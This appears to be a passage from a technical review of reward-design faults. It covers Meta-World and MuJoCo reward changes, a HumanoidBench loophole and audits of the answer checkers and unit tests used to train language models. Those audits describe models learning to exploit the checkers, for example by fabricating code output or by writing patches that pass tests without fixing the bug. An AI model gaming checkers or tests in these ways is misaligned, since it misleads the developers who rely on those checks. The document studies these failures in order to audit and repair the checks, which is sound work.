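Researchers compare algorithms on Meta-World by success rate, which is measured by a test separate from the reward. The scores therefore looked comparable even when the agents had trained on different rewards. Hendawy and colleagues introduced an algorithm called MOORE in 2024 and compared it with two earlier ones, Soft Modularization and PaCo. All three are neural network designs that let an agent use what it learns on one task in others. Soft Modularization's published score came from training on the first reward, while the scores for PaCo and MOORE came from training on the second.

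McLean and colleagues trained all three on both rewards, with ten runs each. The table gives success rates on MT10, a standard selection of ten tasks.

| Algorithm | Reward behind the published score | Published | Rerun on first reward | Rerun on second reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | first | 71.8% | 71.4% | 84.9% |
| PaCo | second | 85.4% | 26.2% | 73.6% |
| MOORE | second | 88.7% | 61.4% | 83.2% |

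In the published comparison, Soft Modularization ranks last of the three methods, 16.9 points behind MOORE. When all three train on the same reward, it ranks first with either reward, though its 1.7-point lead over MOORE on the second reward is too small to show that it is better. Changing the reward raised Soft Modularization's score by 13.5 points, nearly as much as the published gap.

The figures for PaCo are less certain. Elsewhere in the same paper, McLean and colleagues give its published MT10 score as 71.6%, which is much closer to their rerun and would have put PaCo level with Soft Modularization in the published comparison. The figures for MOORE on the full set of 50 tasks also conflict. Its score on the second reward is 65.3% in one table, just behind Soft Modularization's 65.8%, but 72.0% in another, so MOORE may be ahead on that set.

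The reruns also used each algorithm's published settings, which its designers had presumably tuned on the reward they were using. PaCo's drop to 26.2% on the first reward may be partly due to settings tuned for the second. Soft Modularization's settings were presumably tuned for the first reward, but it still did best on the second.

Another algorithm, PCGrad, has a published score of 90% on MT10. McLean and colleagues got 70.5% with the first reward, close to what another group had found. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that no longer exists, so nobody can check this explanation.

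Some users had noticed the change years earlier. Ben-Iwhiwhu, Dick and colleagues (2021), in *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation*, explained that their baseline results differed from the original paper's because the developers had rewritten many of the rewards, and linked to the GitHub discussion that led to the rewrite. Readers could find this information only in an appendix or on the project's discussion pages. Caccia, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning*, started with algorithm settings that another team had designed on the first version of Meta-World, but had to find others because those settings did not work on the second version.

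McLean and colleagues' new release offers both old sets of rewards as options, without adding a third, so researchers can reproduce either kind of result. Its task names end in "v3" with either set, so a paper still has to state which reward it used. They also advise researchers to run rival algorithms themselves instead of copying scores from earlier papers, a practice that would have prevented the mix-up even without version numbers.

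### Why the size of a reward matters

Rescaling a reward does not change the best behaviour in a single task, but it can change the objective of an agent that learns several tasks.

The multi-task algorithms in the experiment all build on Soft Actor-Critic. One of its networks, the value function or Q-function, estimates the return that will follow an action. After each step with reward r, training moves the estimate Q(s, a) towards the target

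y = r + γQ(s′, a′)

by reducing the squared error (Q(s, a) − y)². (The full algorithm adds a bonus for varied actions, which does not matter here.)

Suppose an agent can keep earning the maximum reward at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99. The value to be learned is then about 100 times that reward: 120,000 if the maximum is 1,200, and 1,000 if it is 10. An estimate that is 10% too low has a squared error of

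12,000² = 144,000,000 in the first case

100² = 10,000 in the second

If one network learns both tasks, the same relative error counts 14,400 times as much in the task with the larger reward. Training then mostly corrects the estimates for that task and may barely improve those for the other.

The objective also becomes weighted towards tasks with larger rewards, even if nobody intended this, because the agent maximises its average return over all tasks. A 1% improvement on a task that gives a reward of 1,200 per step adds 12 per step, which is more than the agent could gain by solving a task that gives 10.

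McLean and colleagues found that the Q-function's error was much lower with the second set of rewards, and every multi-task algorithm they tested succeeded more often. They attribute the improvement mainly to the similar scales of the second rewards. This is plausible, but those rewards also differ in form from the first, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scale. Dividing each of the first rewards by its maximum and training again would have been a more direct test.

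Their experiments with two other algorithms, both designed to adapt quickly to unfamiliar tasks, give indirect support. MAML fits a simple formula to the returns in each new batch of data and has no value network to train gradually, so the size of the rewards should matter little. It did about equally well with both sets of rewards. RL² feeds the raw rewards into its network, and it did much worse with the first set.

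### Contact forces stuck at zero

Gym's best-known robot tasks run on the MuJoCo physics engine. They include Ant, a four-legged robot, and Humanoid, a two-legged one, both of which have to move forward without falling. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes the library that has since replaced Gym. Its maintainers, the Farama Foundation, published a history of the tasks, *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, when they released version 5 of the tasks. According to that history, hundreds of papers have used the tasks, and possibly thousands.

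The reward for Ant has four terms, as the Farama Foundation's current documentation gives it:

reward = survival + forward speed − control cost − contact cost

The robot receives a survival reward of 1 for each step it is "healthy", which roughly means upright. The control cost penalises large movements of the joints, and the contact cost penalises hard impacts.

A user reported in a GitHub thread, *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*, that the last 84 of the 111 numbers describing Ant's state were always zero. Those numbers are the contact forces, which should not all be zero when the robot is standing on the ground. An upgrade of the physics engine to MuJoCo 2.0 caused the problem, which also affected Humanoid. Without contact forces, the contact cost was also zero, so Ant-v2's reward depended on which version of MuJoCo a laboratory had installed.

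The change in the reward itself was small for Ant. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.mujoco_envs.ant*, a copy of the task for another library, lists a default weight of 0.0005 and limits each force to between −1 and 1. The cost is the weight times the sum of the squared forces, so it can never exceed

0.0005 × 84 = 0.042 per step

Over a full episode of 1,000 steps, that adds up to at most 42, compared with 1,000 for staying upright. Losing 84 inputs may well have mattered more, because the agent could no longer sense its contact with the ground.

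Participants in the thread disagreed about what this meant for published work. One argued that scores from different MuJoCo versions were not comparable, but that two algorithms could still be compared if both had used the same version. Another worried that the ranking of two algorithms across a whole set of papers might have been reversed under the older version. That worry is reasonable, since the driving experiments with CaRL and Roach showed that a reward change can suit some training conditions and not others.

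A maintainer proposed requiring the older version of MuJoCo. The documentation later recommended an older version of the connecting software for reporting results with contact forces. The tasks' version numbers stayed the same.

The next version changed the reward again.

| Version of Ant | Contact cost |
|---|---|
| 2 and 3, with older MuJoCo | Included |
| 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 | In the formula, but always 0 |
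| 4 | Left out unless the user asks for contact forces |
| 5 | Included |

The maintainers technically kept Gym's promise, because version 4 had a new number. But in a December 2022 discussion reproduced by Lightrun, one of them admitted they had not realised that leaving out the contact cost would affect the return. Another suggested adding a note to the documentation, which would avoid the need for a version 5. Readers need such a note because a new version number shows only that something has changed.

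Researchers usually score agents on these tasks by their return, unlike on Meta-World, so changing the reward changes both what an agent learns from and how its success is measured. An agent that behaves identically in versions 4 and 5 can get different scores.

### Survival pay for fallen robots

Version 5 also corrected the survival reward. Until then, some tasks gave it on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. The Farama Foundation's older documentation for Hopper, a one-legged robot, describes this reward as one for being healthy after the step, which shows that the code rewarded fallen robots by mistake.

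The default settings end the episode as soon as the robot becomes unhealthy, so a robot could not lie on the ground and keep collecting 1 per step. The fault added at most one extra reward of 1 per episode. A robot that fell on its fifth step received 5 instead of 4. One that stayed up for all 1,000 steps received 1,000 with or without the fault, so scores for agents that had learned to stay upright barely changed.

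The Farama Foundation reports that agents learn faster after the correction. This small change may have an effect because an extra point is a large share of what an untrained robot earns. The termination condition kept the fault in the reward from becoming a serious loophole.

Version 5 made other corrections relevant to an audit. One robot's feet had different friction, 0.9 on the right and 1.9 on the left, which made its task lopsided even though the reward was not at fault. The program also reported some individual reward terms incorrectly. The entry for the control cost sometimes contained the contact cost, and sometimes omitted its weight. The agent still received the correct total, but anyone who analysed the reward from these entries would have reached wrong conclusions about which terms mattered.

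The maintainers still raise version numbers for fixes like this. For example, the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes* for April 2026 announce a new version of a small taxi-driving task because its rain option had not worked as documented.

### Rewards computed in the wrong order

In Pusher, a robot arm has to push an object to a goal. Its reward penalises the distance from the object to the goal, the distance from the arm to the object, and large movements. The Farama Foundation's version history records that, before version 5, the program measured both distances before it simulated the effect of the action. In outline, the faulty and corrected code look like this:

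```python
# Before version 5
reward = distance_reward(state)
state = simulate(state, action)

# Version 5
state = simulate(state, action)
reward = distance_reward(state)
```

In the old order, the agent's reward depended on where things were before it acted, so the reward for each push arrived one step late.

The effect on the return is easy to work out. Let d₀ be the distance reward in the starting state, d₁ the one after the first action, and so on. Without a discount, an episode of T steps gives

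old: d₀ + d₁ + … + d_(T−1)

new: d₁ + d₂ + … + d_T

The two sums differ only by d₀ − d_T. If the object starts 0.4 metres from the goal and ends on it, the old return from the distance term is 0.4 lower, however long the episode lasts. The fault therefore hardly affects which behaviour is best, although a delayed reward may slow learning. Gou and Lu's pendulum experiments showed that such a delay is hard to notice from a learning curve.

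The same release increased the object's density, which had been lower than that of air. The Farama Foundation's earlier version history for Pusher, which ran up to version 4, listed new simulator software and longer time limits but neither of these faults, so readers of papers that used version 4 could not learn of them from the documentation of the time.

Faults in a reward also spread to benchmarks that reuse it. The Farama Foundation's *ma pusher* describes a variant in which several agents control the arm together. The agents all receive Gymnasium's Pusher reward, so the variant used the faulty order until its own version 1 switched to the corrected task.

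A mistake in the order of two operations did much more damage in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. In one mode, the program sets a new goal whenever the robot reaches the old one. According to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* from September 2023, the program moved the goal before calculating the reward. The robot was then no longer at the goal, so the reward was always zero and the agent had nothing to learn from. The simulator in the invented driving example has the same fault, because it resets the car before checking for a collision. The maintainers of AntMaze reversed the order and raised the version number to 4.

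### A reward for walking that pays for rocking in place

Comparing versions reveals only the faults that maintainers have corrected. Researchers can find others by looking for bad behaviour that scores well under the current reward. In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reported a test of this kind on two tasks from HumanoidBench, a benchmark for simulated humanoid robots.

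The walking reward multiplies scores for an upright posture, for moving forward at close to 1 metre per second, and for using little effort. The crawling reward replaces the upright posture with a low one and requires the robot to stay inside a tunnel. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and a return of 700 counts as success.

The two researchers who rated clips for task completion also rated how natural the movement looked. Their clips included 67 policies that had learned one of these tasks. They did not know which method had produced each clip, but they knew the study's purpose. Nine of the policies exceeded 75% of the reference reward, the reward that comes with the benchmark. The raters judged all nine unnatural, meaning that the robot did not move as they expected; some robots flailed their way forward.

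The two raters were also the researchers, which would make their ratings weak evidence in a close case. This case was not close, since 70 of the 73 ratings for naturalness were the lowest possible, and the raters gave every one with high confidence. But the result for the nine is weaker because almost every robot looked unnatural whatever reward it earned. All nine would probably have looked unnatural even if the reward had no bearing on how the robots moved.

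The policies trained on rewards written by a language model, not directly on the reference reward. Most of the study's methods used the reference reward to choose among the model's attempts, so any loophole in it could still have influenced the search. But odd gaits might also have come from the model-written rewards or the learning algorithm.

To rule out the learning algorithm as the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hops along facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both earned about as much reference reward as the nine learned policies. This is stronger evidence than the ratings, which depend on a panel's judgment, because a robot rocking in place is clearly not walking.

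The likely explanation is that the reward looks at the robot's speed at each moment. Suppose that moving backwards scores 0 for speed, and that the robot has perfect scores for posture and effort. If it rocks forward at 1 metre per second half of the time and back again for the other half, it earns

500 × 1 + 500 × 0 = 500

which is 71% of the 700 needed for success, and it has gone nowhere. The bicycle that rode in circles also gained from moving towards its goal and lost nothing when it moved away.

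The researchers' own score for these tasks uses average speed over the whole episode, which would close this loophole because forward and backward movements cancel out. It would still accept the backwards hop, since the robot does travel forward and the score doesn't depend on which way it faces. Whether that is a fault depends on the benchmark's purpose, since it might not matter for studying balance but would matter for a robot meant to walk through an office.

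On Meta-World, which has a separate test for whether the arm has completed its task, the rated clips averaged 0.67 out of 1 on the benchmark score and 0.69 in human ratings of completion. On HumanoidBench, the clips averaged 0.33 on the reference reward and 0.10 in human ratings.

A reward does not have to resemble the reference reward to train a good policy. The researchers measured the difference between model-written and reference rewards with EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. It is 0 when two rewards favour the same behaviour and about 0.7 when they are unrelated. On Meta-World, the model's best rewards were typically 0.2 to 0.3 away from the reference. The rank correlation between distance and score was −0.08 on Meta-World and 0.08 on the MuJoCo tasks, so being closer to the reference did not predict better results.

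EPIC, at least as the researchers used it, would not reliably find loopholes like the one on HumanoidBench. They compared the rewards on steps taken by competent policies, and a competent walker does not rock in place. Two reward functions could agree on every step of a normal walk even if only one of them rewarded rocking.

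## Audits of test-based rewards for training language models

Several audits from 2025 and 2026 tested the short programs that check answers when language models are trained on mathematics or programming, and found that many of these programs make frequent mistakes. Checking such answers seems to avoid the difficulty of writing a reward for walking, since an answer is either right or wrong. The HumanoidBench reward could be earned by rocking in place because it is hard to write down everything that walking involves.

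### How a checker becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a language model writes a complete response to a problem, and a hand-written program called the checker gives the response a reward of 1 if it seems right and 0 if not. In mathematics, the checker extracts the final answer, standardizes its notation and compares it with a stored reference answer. In programming, it runs the model's code on unit tests, which are inputs with known correct results. The checker is therefore a reward function, and a very sparse one, because the only reward comes at the end of the response.

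A checker can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive rewards wrong work, and a false negative refuses right work. GRPO, a widely used training method, shows what each does. The model writes a group of responses to the same problem, and each response gets a score called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct.

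| What the checker does | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Judges all eight correctly | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Refuses one right response | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Refuses both right responses | none rewarded | 0 |
| Accepts one wrong response | +1.29 | −0.77 |

If the checker rejects a correct response, training makes that response less likely, just as it does with incorrect ones. If the checker rejects every response to a problem, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. An incorrect response that the checker accepts is reinforced as strongly as a correct one.

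False positives matter most on hard problems, where few responses are right. Suppose a checker accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones, and only 50 of 1,000 responses are right. It rewards 45 right responses and 95 wrong ones, so about two-thirds of the rewards go to wrong responses.

The model can still learn from such a checker if the errors are random. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) summarises a checker by

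J = share of right responses accepted − share of wrong responses accepted

which is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 here. In this theory, wrong responses die out if J is above 0 and take over if it is below 0, and noise mostly changes how long that takes.

Real checkers repeat the same mistakes, and a model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. Random errors delayed learning but hardly affected the final result. Rejecting correct answers in one format also only delayed learning, because the model switched to another format. When the checker accepted near misses, however, it was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50, so all the rewards in a group were equal and learning stalled.

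In other runs, the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model opened its answers with it and otherwise worked mostly as before. When it was "python", the model began writing code and making up the output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports accuracy of 85.6% with the perfect checker, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". A checker's average error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much harm it will do. In one comparison, training collapsed when the tolerance around the right answer was lopsided but only stalled when it was symmetric, even though the symmetric tolerance accepted more wrong answers.

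### Checkers for mathematical answers

Rule-based checkers for mathematics often reject correct answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on problems from four public training sets. They compared the checkers' results with a language model's verdicts, which agreed closely with people's on a sample of 1,000. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on the most challenging set. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

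Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *TinyV* that 38.5% of the 226,000 responses one checker had marked wrong were right. The team had generated about a million responses in all, so if the checker accepted most of the rest, it rejected roughly one in ten of the right responses, which fits the other audits. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were ordinary words in an answer, formatting and differences in notation.

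The checker rejected correct responses more often in training, where Xu and colleagues used harder problems. About 20% of responses were correct but rejected. Early in training, the checker found no correct response for 50% of problems, while language models judging the same responses found none for 35%. The model therefore learned nothing from about 15% of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

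*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audits four checkers without anyone having to judge the answers. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so any rejection is a proven error. The checkers returned 307,420 verdicts, including some on answers that Xin had deliberately made wrong.

| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text-matching checker | 95.2% |
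| Three-stage checker (text, number, algebra) | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8% |

Models don't produce every rewriting equally often, so these percentages are not error rates for real responses. They also cover different sets of answers, because Xin scored each checker only on the kinds it is supposed to handle. But the bottom two rows are for the same software with different settings, and the two versions gave different results on about half of the pairs. With the default settings, 93% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Programmers could easily fix most of these.

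The three-stage checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.0001, however large the number. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000. An answer that is off by one is wrong in a counting problem, but the checker accepted every off-by-one answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and none when it was smaller.

Researchers can also use a language model as the checker, but it tends to accept more wrong answers. On one standard set of problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Combining the two methods can work better. Huang and colleagues used a small language model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, and the trained model's average score rose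 from 55.0 to 57.3. When they fine-tuned a model for checking, it judged fixed examples more accurately but was easier to fool during training. Accuracy on a fixed set of responses is therefore not enough to show that a checker is safe to use as a reward.

### Tests in public programming sets

CodeContests, a large public collection of programming contest problems, shows how preventing wrong programs from passing can cause correct ones to fail. Contest websites don't publish all their tests, and many wrong programs pass when there are only a few. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the collection, reports that extra tests and filtering cut the estimated false-positive rate from 62% to 4%. But the filtering covered only the validation and test problems, so the 4% rate may not hold for the training problems.

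The extra tests came from altering existing inputs, and some altered inputs broke the rules of the problem, for instance by using zero where the problem specifies a positive number. Correct programs can produce different outputs on such inputs. Other tests accept only one output when several are correct. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that for 35 of 122 problems, at least one program that the collection lists as correct failed the collection's tests.

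Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CodeContests+*, checked all 1.18 million generated tests and found only 67.1% valid. *CodeHacker* (2026) reports about 71% valid for a sample of 2,000 problems. Wang and colleagues also ran real contest entries against the tests. On more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems, the tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, so a model could rarely earn a reward on them.

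The repair of the collection used one language model to write programs that generate test inputs and another to write programs that check those inputs against the problem's rules. It also added custom checkers for problems with several correct outputs. A large model trained on the best of the repaired problems did slightly better than one trained on the original collection, with a success rate on medium problems of 81.2% compared with 78.6%.

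In *CodeContests-O*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) improved the tests further by running them on programs known to be right or wrong and having a language model fix the errors this revealed. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each collection. Before this training, the model scored 25.1% on a separate set of contest problems. J in the table is calculated from their acceptance rates.

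| Collection | Right programs accepted | Wrong programs accepted | J | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardTests | 68.1% | 10.8% | 0.57 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests | 85.2% | 18.5% | 0.67 | 27.1% |
| CodeContests+ (smallest version) | 85.7% | 14.0% | 0.72 | 26.5% |
| CodeContests+ (largest version) | 83.8% | 10.7% | 0.73 | 29.6% |
| CodeContests-O | 89.4% | 9.1% | 0.80 | 34.6% |

The scores roughly follow J, although the collections don't all contain the same problems. The tests in HardTests accept few incorrect programs, but they also reject nearly a third of correct ones, and training on HardTests helped little.

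The two audits of CodeContests are hard to reconcile. If more than 4,000 of 10,166 problems accept at most a tenth of correct programs, the average acceptance rate per problem is at most about 65%, but Cai and colleagues report 85%. They first discarded "correct" programs that failed the sample tests printed with each problem. They may also have used custom checkers for problems with several right outputs, which would raise acceptance further. The false-negative rate therefore depends heavily on how an auditor runs the tests.

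In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 simple programming tasks to isolate the effect of false positives. One group earned rewards from the original tests, about three per task, and the other from a replacement set of about 105 per task. The small test sets inflated the training reward by 8.4 percentage points, but the two groups differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks.

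On inspection, about half of the 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set were actually wrong. The models did not produce more of them as training went on, and the wrong programs had no common pattern that a model could have learned. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained for 400 steps. The same may not hold for stronger models, since larger networks in Pan and colleagues' experiments exploited flaws that smaller ones did not.

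Zhang also showed that a check that needs little compute can find weak tests before training. It takes 16 sample programs per task and counts those that pass the original tests but fail the larger set. These counts had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the number of wrongly rewarded programs that later appeared in training. Such checks are needed because the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrong responses that a checker accepts, as Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*.

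### An audit of software repair tasks

Models also train on longer tasks that require fixing a reported bug in a real software project. The reward is 1 if the project's tests then pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked how many such tasks would accept a wrong fix. The paper appeared in June 2026, and later revisions corrected its main results.

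Rajan examined 49 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, all from two Python projects. A language model received the bug report, the relevant tests and the start of the reference fix, and tried to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. A program ran the tests on each patch, then compared every passing patch with the reference fix, both as text and by running the two on 6 to 12 further inputs. Rajan counted a task as hackable if a passing patch behaved differently from the reference fix on any of these inputs.

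| Language model writing the patches | Hackable tasks | Difference on a case in the fault report |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The last column is the safer measure of real flaws, because a patch that differs only on some other input may be a valid alternative. The rate also depends on the attacker, so it doesn't measure the tests alone. In R2E-Gym, a collection made for training, 2 to 4 of 16 usable tasks were hackable.

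The June version reported 28.6% instead of 22.4% because the supposedly wrong patches in three of its 14 hackable tasks were the reference fix itself. This mistake is easy to make, since the shortest patch that passes the tests is often correct. Of the passing patches Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote without seeing the reference fix, 31% matched it.

Most of the flaws are gaps in test coverage. Some wrong patches pass because they handle only the inputs in the tests, some because they behave properly only while a test is running, and others because they fix only part of the fault or break something the tests don't check. For a few tasks, the tests checked only unrelated changes that developers made alongside the fix. SWE-bench Verified also has tests that reject correct solutions. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks.

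Tests that can accept wrong patches may not accept many in practice. Rajan looked for wrong patches in the recorded work used to train an open coding model, which the model's developers had kept because it passed the tests. Of 873 patches, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case in the fault report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. The share judged wrong was 5.4% for recorded work from R2E-Gym and 2.3% for a newer collection from NVIDIA. No person checked these judgements. For DeepSWE, a newer benchmark, Rajan confirmed only 0.9% of the leading models' passing patches as wrong, while another team's tool rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The two audits covered different attempts and used different standards of proof, but the gap is too large to treat either figure as the true rate.

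Repairing the tests was harder than finding their flaws. Rajan had a language model write new tests to catch the wrong patches, but 61.9% of the new tests failed on the reference fix, so they would have replaced false positives with false negatives. When the repair process did not screen out such tests, a language model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. The June version had relied on such judgements when it reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

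Rajan later required every new test to pass on the reference fix and fail on the wrong patch when run. This produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in the coding model's training data. Each test catches one known wrong patch, but a different wrong patch might still pass.

### Recurring failures in a wider survey

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025 on training models to write, repair and test software. Its table of recurring failures has three rows.

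| Failure | When it arises | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned substitute | The reward measures similarity to a reference program | Similar code can still be wrong or insecure |
| Sparse and costly feedback | The reward comes from running tests after long sessions | The model gets few, noisy rewards |
| Reward hacking and drift | A trained model supplies the reward | Its judgements can be gamed or become unreliable |

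The first and last rows of the table give reasons to run the code, which Masud and colleagues recommend wherever possible. They describe rewards based on running code as faithful to how programs behave. The table gives examples but no counts, and it has no row for tests that accept wrong programs or reject correct ones. Those were the main faults found by the audits of CodeContests and SWE-bench Verified, so a designer who followed the table could stop using a poor substitute for running the code and still end up with unreliable tests.

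### What carries over from driving rewards

Test-based rewards have gaps in coverage much like those in other hand-written rewards. A test suite with no empty-list case gives a model no reason to handle empty lists, just as the invented driving reward gives a car no reason to stop at red lights. A reward may also be undefined for behaviour that its author did not expect, such as a correct answer written in words. Records are incomplete here too. Xin notes that papers almost never state their checker's settings, so two scores on the same problems may not be comparable, as happened with the two rewards named Meta-World.

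A pass-or-fail reward has only one term, so no one has to weigh a metre of progress against a collision. The model also receives it only once, at the end, so it can't build up reward by going back and forth like the bicycle. The reward still encourages some risk-taking, however. A wrong answer and an honest "I don't know" both earn 0, so guessing is worthwhile no matter how small the chance of being right. Learning to guess may be harmless in a programming contest, but it is a bad habit for a model that people will ask for advice.

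When designers add other terms to a test-based reward, they must again choose weights. Masud and colleagues found that fixed weighted sums are common, for example of test results and similarity to a reference program. With GRPO, even a tiny weight can matter. If four programs all fail the tests and have similarities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, a weight of 0.01 gives them rewards of 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as with a weight of 1. So whenever all the programs fail, the model trains only to resemble the reference.

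Masud and colleagues advise against summing rewards in a way that lets such scores make up for failed tests. Posterior-GRPO, one system they describe, adds its extra score only when a program passes its tests. CaRL's driving reward is similar in that a car earns nothing for staying in its lane unless it makes progress.

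## Restricted languages for stating rewards

The advice to count extra scores only when a program passes its tests is easy to follow, but a later edit can easily undo it. Reward functions are ordinary code, so anyone editing one can add any term with any weight. A restricted specification language allows only certain constructs, so some properties hold automatically or a program can check them.

The examples below restate the invented driving task, which is to cover a 1,000-metre route, hit nothing and preferably stay near the lane centre.

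### Reward machines

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a reward as a finite automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states. At each time step, the machine receives the events that are currently true, such as `arrived` or `collided`, moves to its next state and emits a reward. The compact notation in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) lists each move as an old state, a new state, a condition and a reward:

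```
<driving, driving, not arrived and not collided,  0>
<driving, done,    arrived and not collided,      1>
<driving, crashed, collided,                     -c>
```

The episode ends when the machine reaches `done` or `crashed`, so the author specifies these endings together with the rewards. The states also record what has already happened. If the car has to collect a passenger first, the author adds a state for driving with the passenger on board, and the car earns the reward of 1 only if the machine is in that state when the car arrives.

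This is a simple reward machine, in which every move emits a fixed number. It can't give reward in proportion to distance, because its input is a list of events and no reward machine can count without limit. The possible returns are easy to work out, and here every episode returns 1, 0 or −c. By the driving audit's risk calculation, driving is worthwhile when the car completes more than c successful trips per crash. A program can also search the machine for loops with a positive total reward, where an agent might collect reward for ever. The search can't establish whether such a loop is a mistake, because some tasks, such as patrolling a building, have no end.

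The author still chooses every number. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' main example, a robot earns 1 for delivering coffee, and breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward. If c is also 0 in the driving machine, the car should set off no matter how small its chance of arriving. The general form of the language is even less restrictive because each state can emit a reward function instead of a number, so a machine with one state can contain the original Python function and all its flaws.

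The author also has to supply a labelling function, the code that decides which events are true. If the simulator resets the car before that code runs, `collided` is never true and the machine never reaches `crashed`. Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that engineers have to write this code for each environment, often using the simulator's internal state. In their system, a language model writes the machine and a model that interprets images labels the events. Wrong labels can put the machine in the wrong state and harm learning, so the system tracks the probability of each state. The machine can also filter out some errors. If the agent must unlock a drawer before opening it, a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task on its own. In *ARM-FM* (2025), models also write reward machines from task descriptions, but according to Parac and colleagues, the labelling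 function is based on the environment's source code.

### Temporal logic, pass or fail and by degree

Formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) describe whole sequences of steps. G(x) means that x always holds, F(x) that it holds at least once, and X(x) that it holds at the next step. The formula x U y means that y eventually holds and that x holds until then. Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and time windows. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, present both as languages for specifying what robots should do. In STL, the driving task might be

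```
F[0,360](to_go < 5) and G[0,360](gap > 0)
```

To satisfy this formula, the car must come within 5 metres of its destination in 360 seconds and keep its distance from the nearest object above zero throughout.

The simplest reward based on a formula is 1 at the end of an episode that satisfies it and 0 otherwise. The average return is then the probability of satisfying the formula. The author has no weights to choose, and the agent can't build up reward by repeating a behavior. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) covers how a program can check whether several STL requirements contradict each other before anyone trains an agent. But a crashed car and a parked car both violate the formula and earn 0, so once again the car gets a higher expected return by setting off, however small its chance of arriving.

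This reward is also very sparse. Some researchers therefore use a graded reading, called robustness semantics in *GradSTL* (2025), which measures how far an episode is from breaking or satisfying the formula. In this reading, "and" takes the lower of two scores, G takes the lowest score over time and F takes the highest:

score = min(highest value of 5 − to_go, lowest value of gap)

| Drive | Pass or fail | Graded |
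|---|---|---|
| Arrives, with a closest gap of 0.3 metres | 1 | 0.3 |
| Crashes halfway | 0 | −495 |
| Stays parked | 0 | −995 |

The graded score ranks crashing halfway above staying parked, as most of the audited driving rewards do. Both cars stop far from the destination, and that shortfall determines their scores, outweighing the gap of zero at the moment of the crash. Dividing the distance to the destination by 1,000 doesn't change the ranking. To rank the crash lower, the author has to score a collision well below zero, for instance at −10, and that number acts as a weight.

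Averaging the graded score can also favour a car that sometimes breaks a rule over one that always follows it. Suppose the car must leave cyclists at least 1 metre of room, and its score is the gap in metres minus 1. A car that always leaves 1.2 metres averages 0.2. One that leaves 2 metres on half its trips and breaks the rule by leaving 0.8 metres on the other half averages 0.4.

### SPECTRL and RLang

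Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020) introduced SPECTRL, a smaller language based on temporal logic, in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*. It has four constructs: `achieve`, `ensuring`, a semicolon for doing one task after another, and `or`.

```
achieve at_destination ensuring no_collision
```

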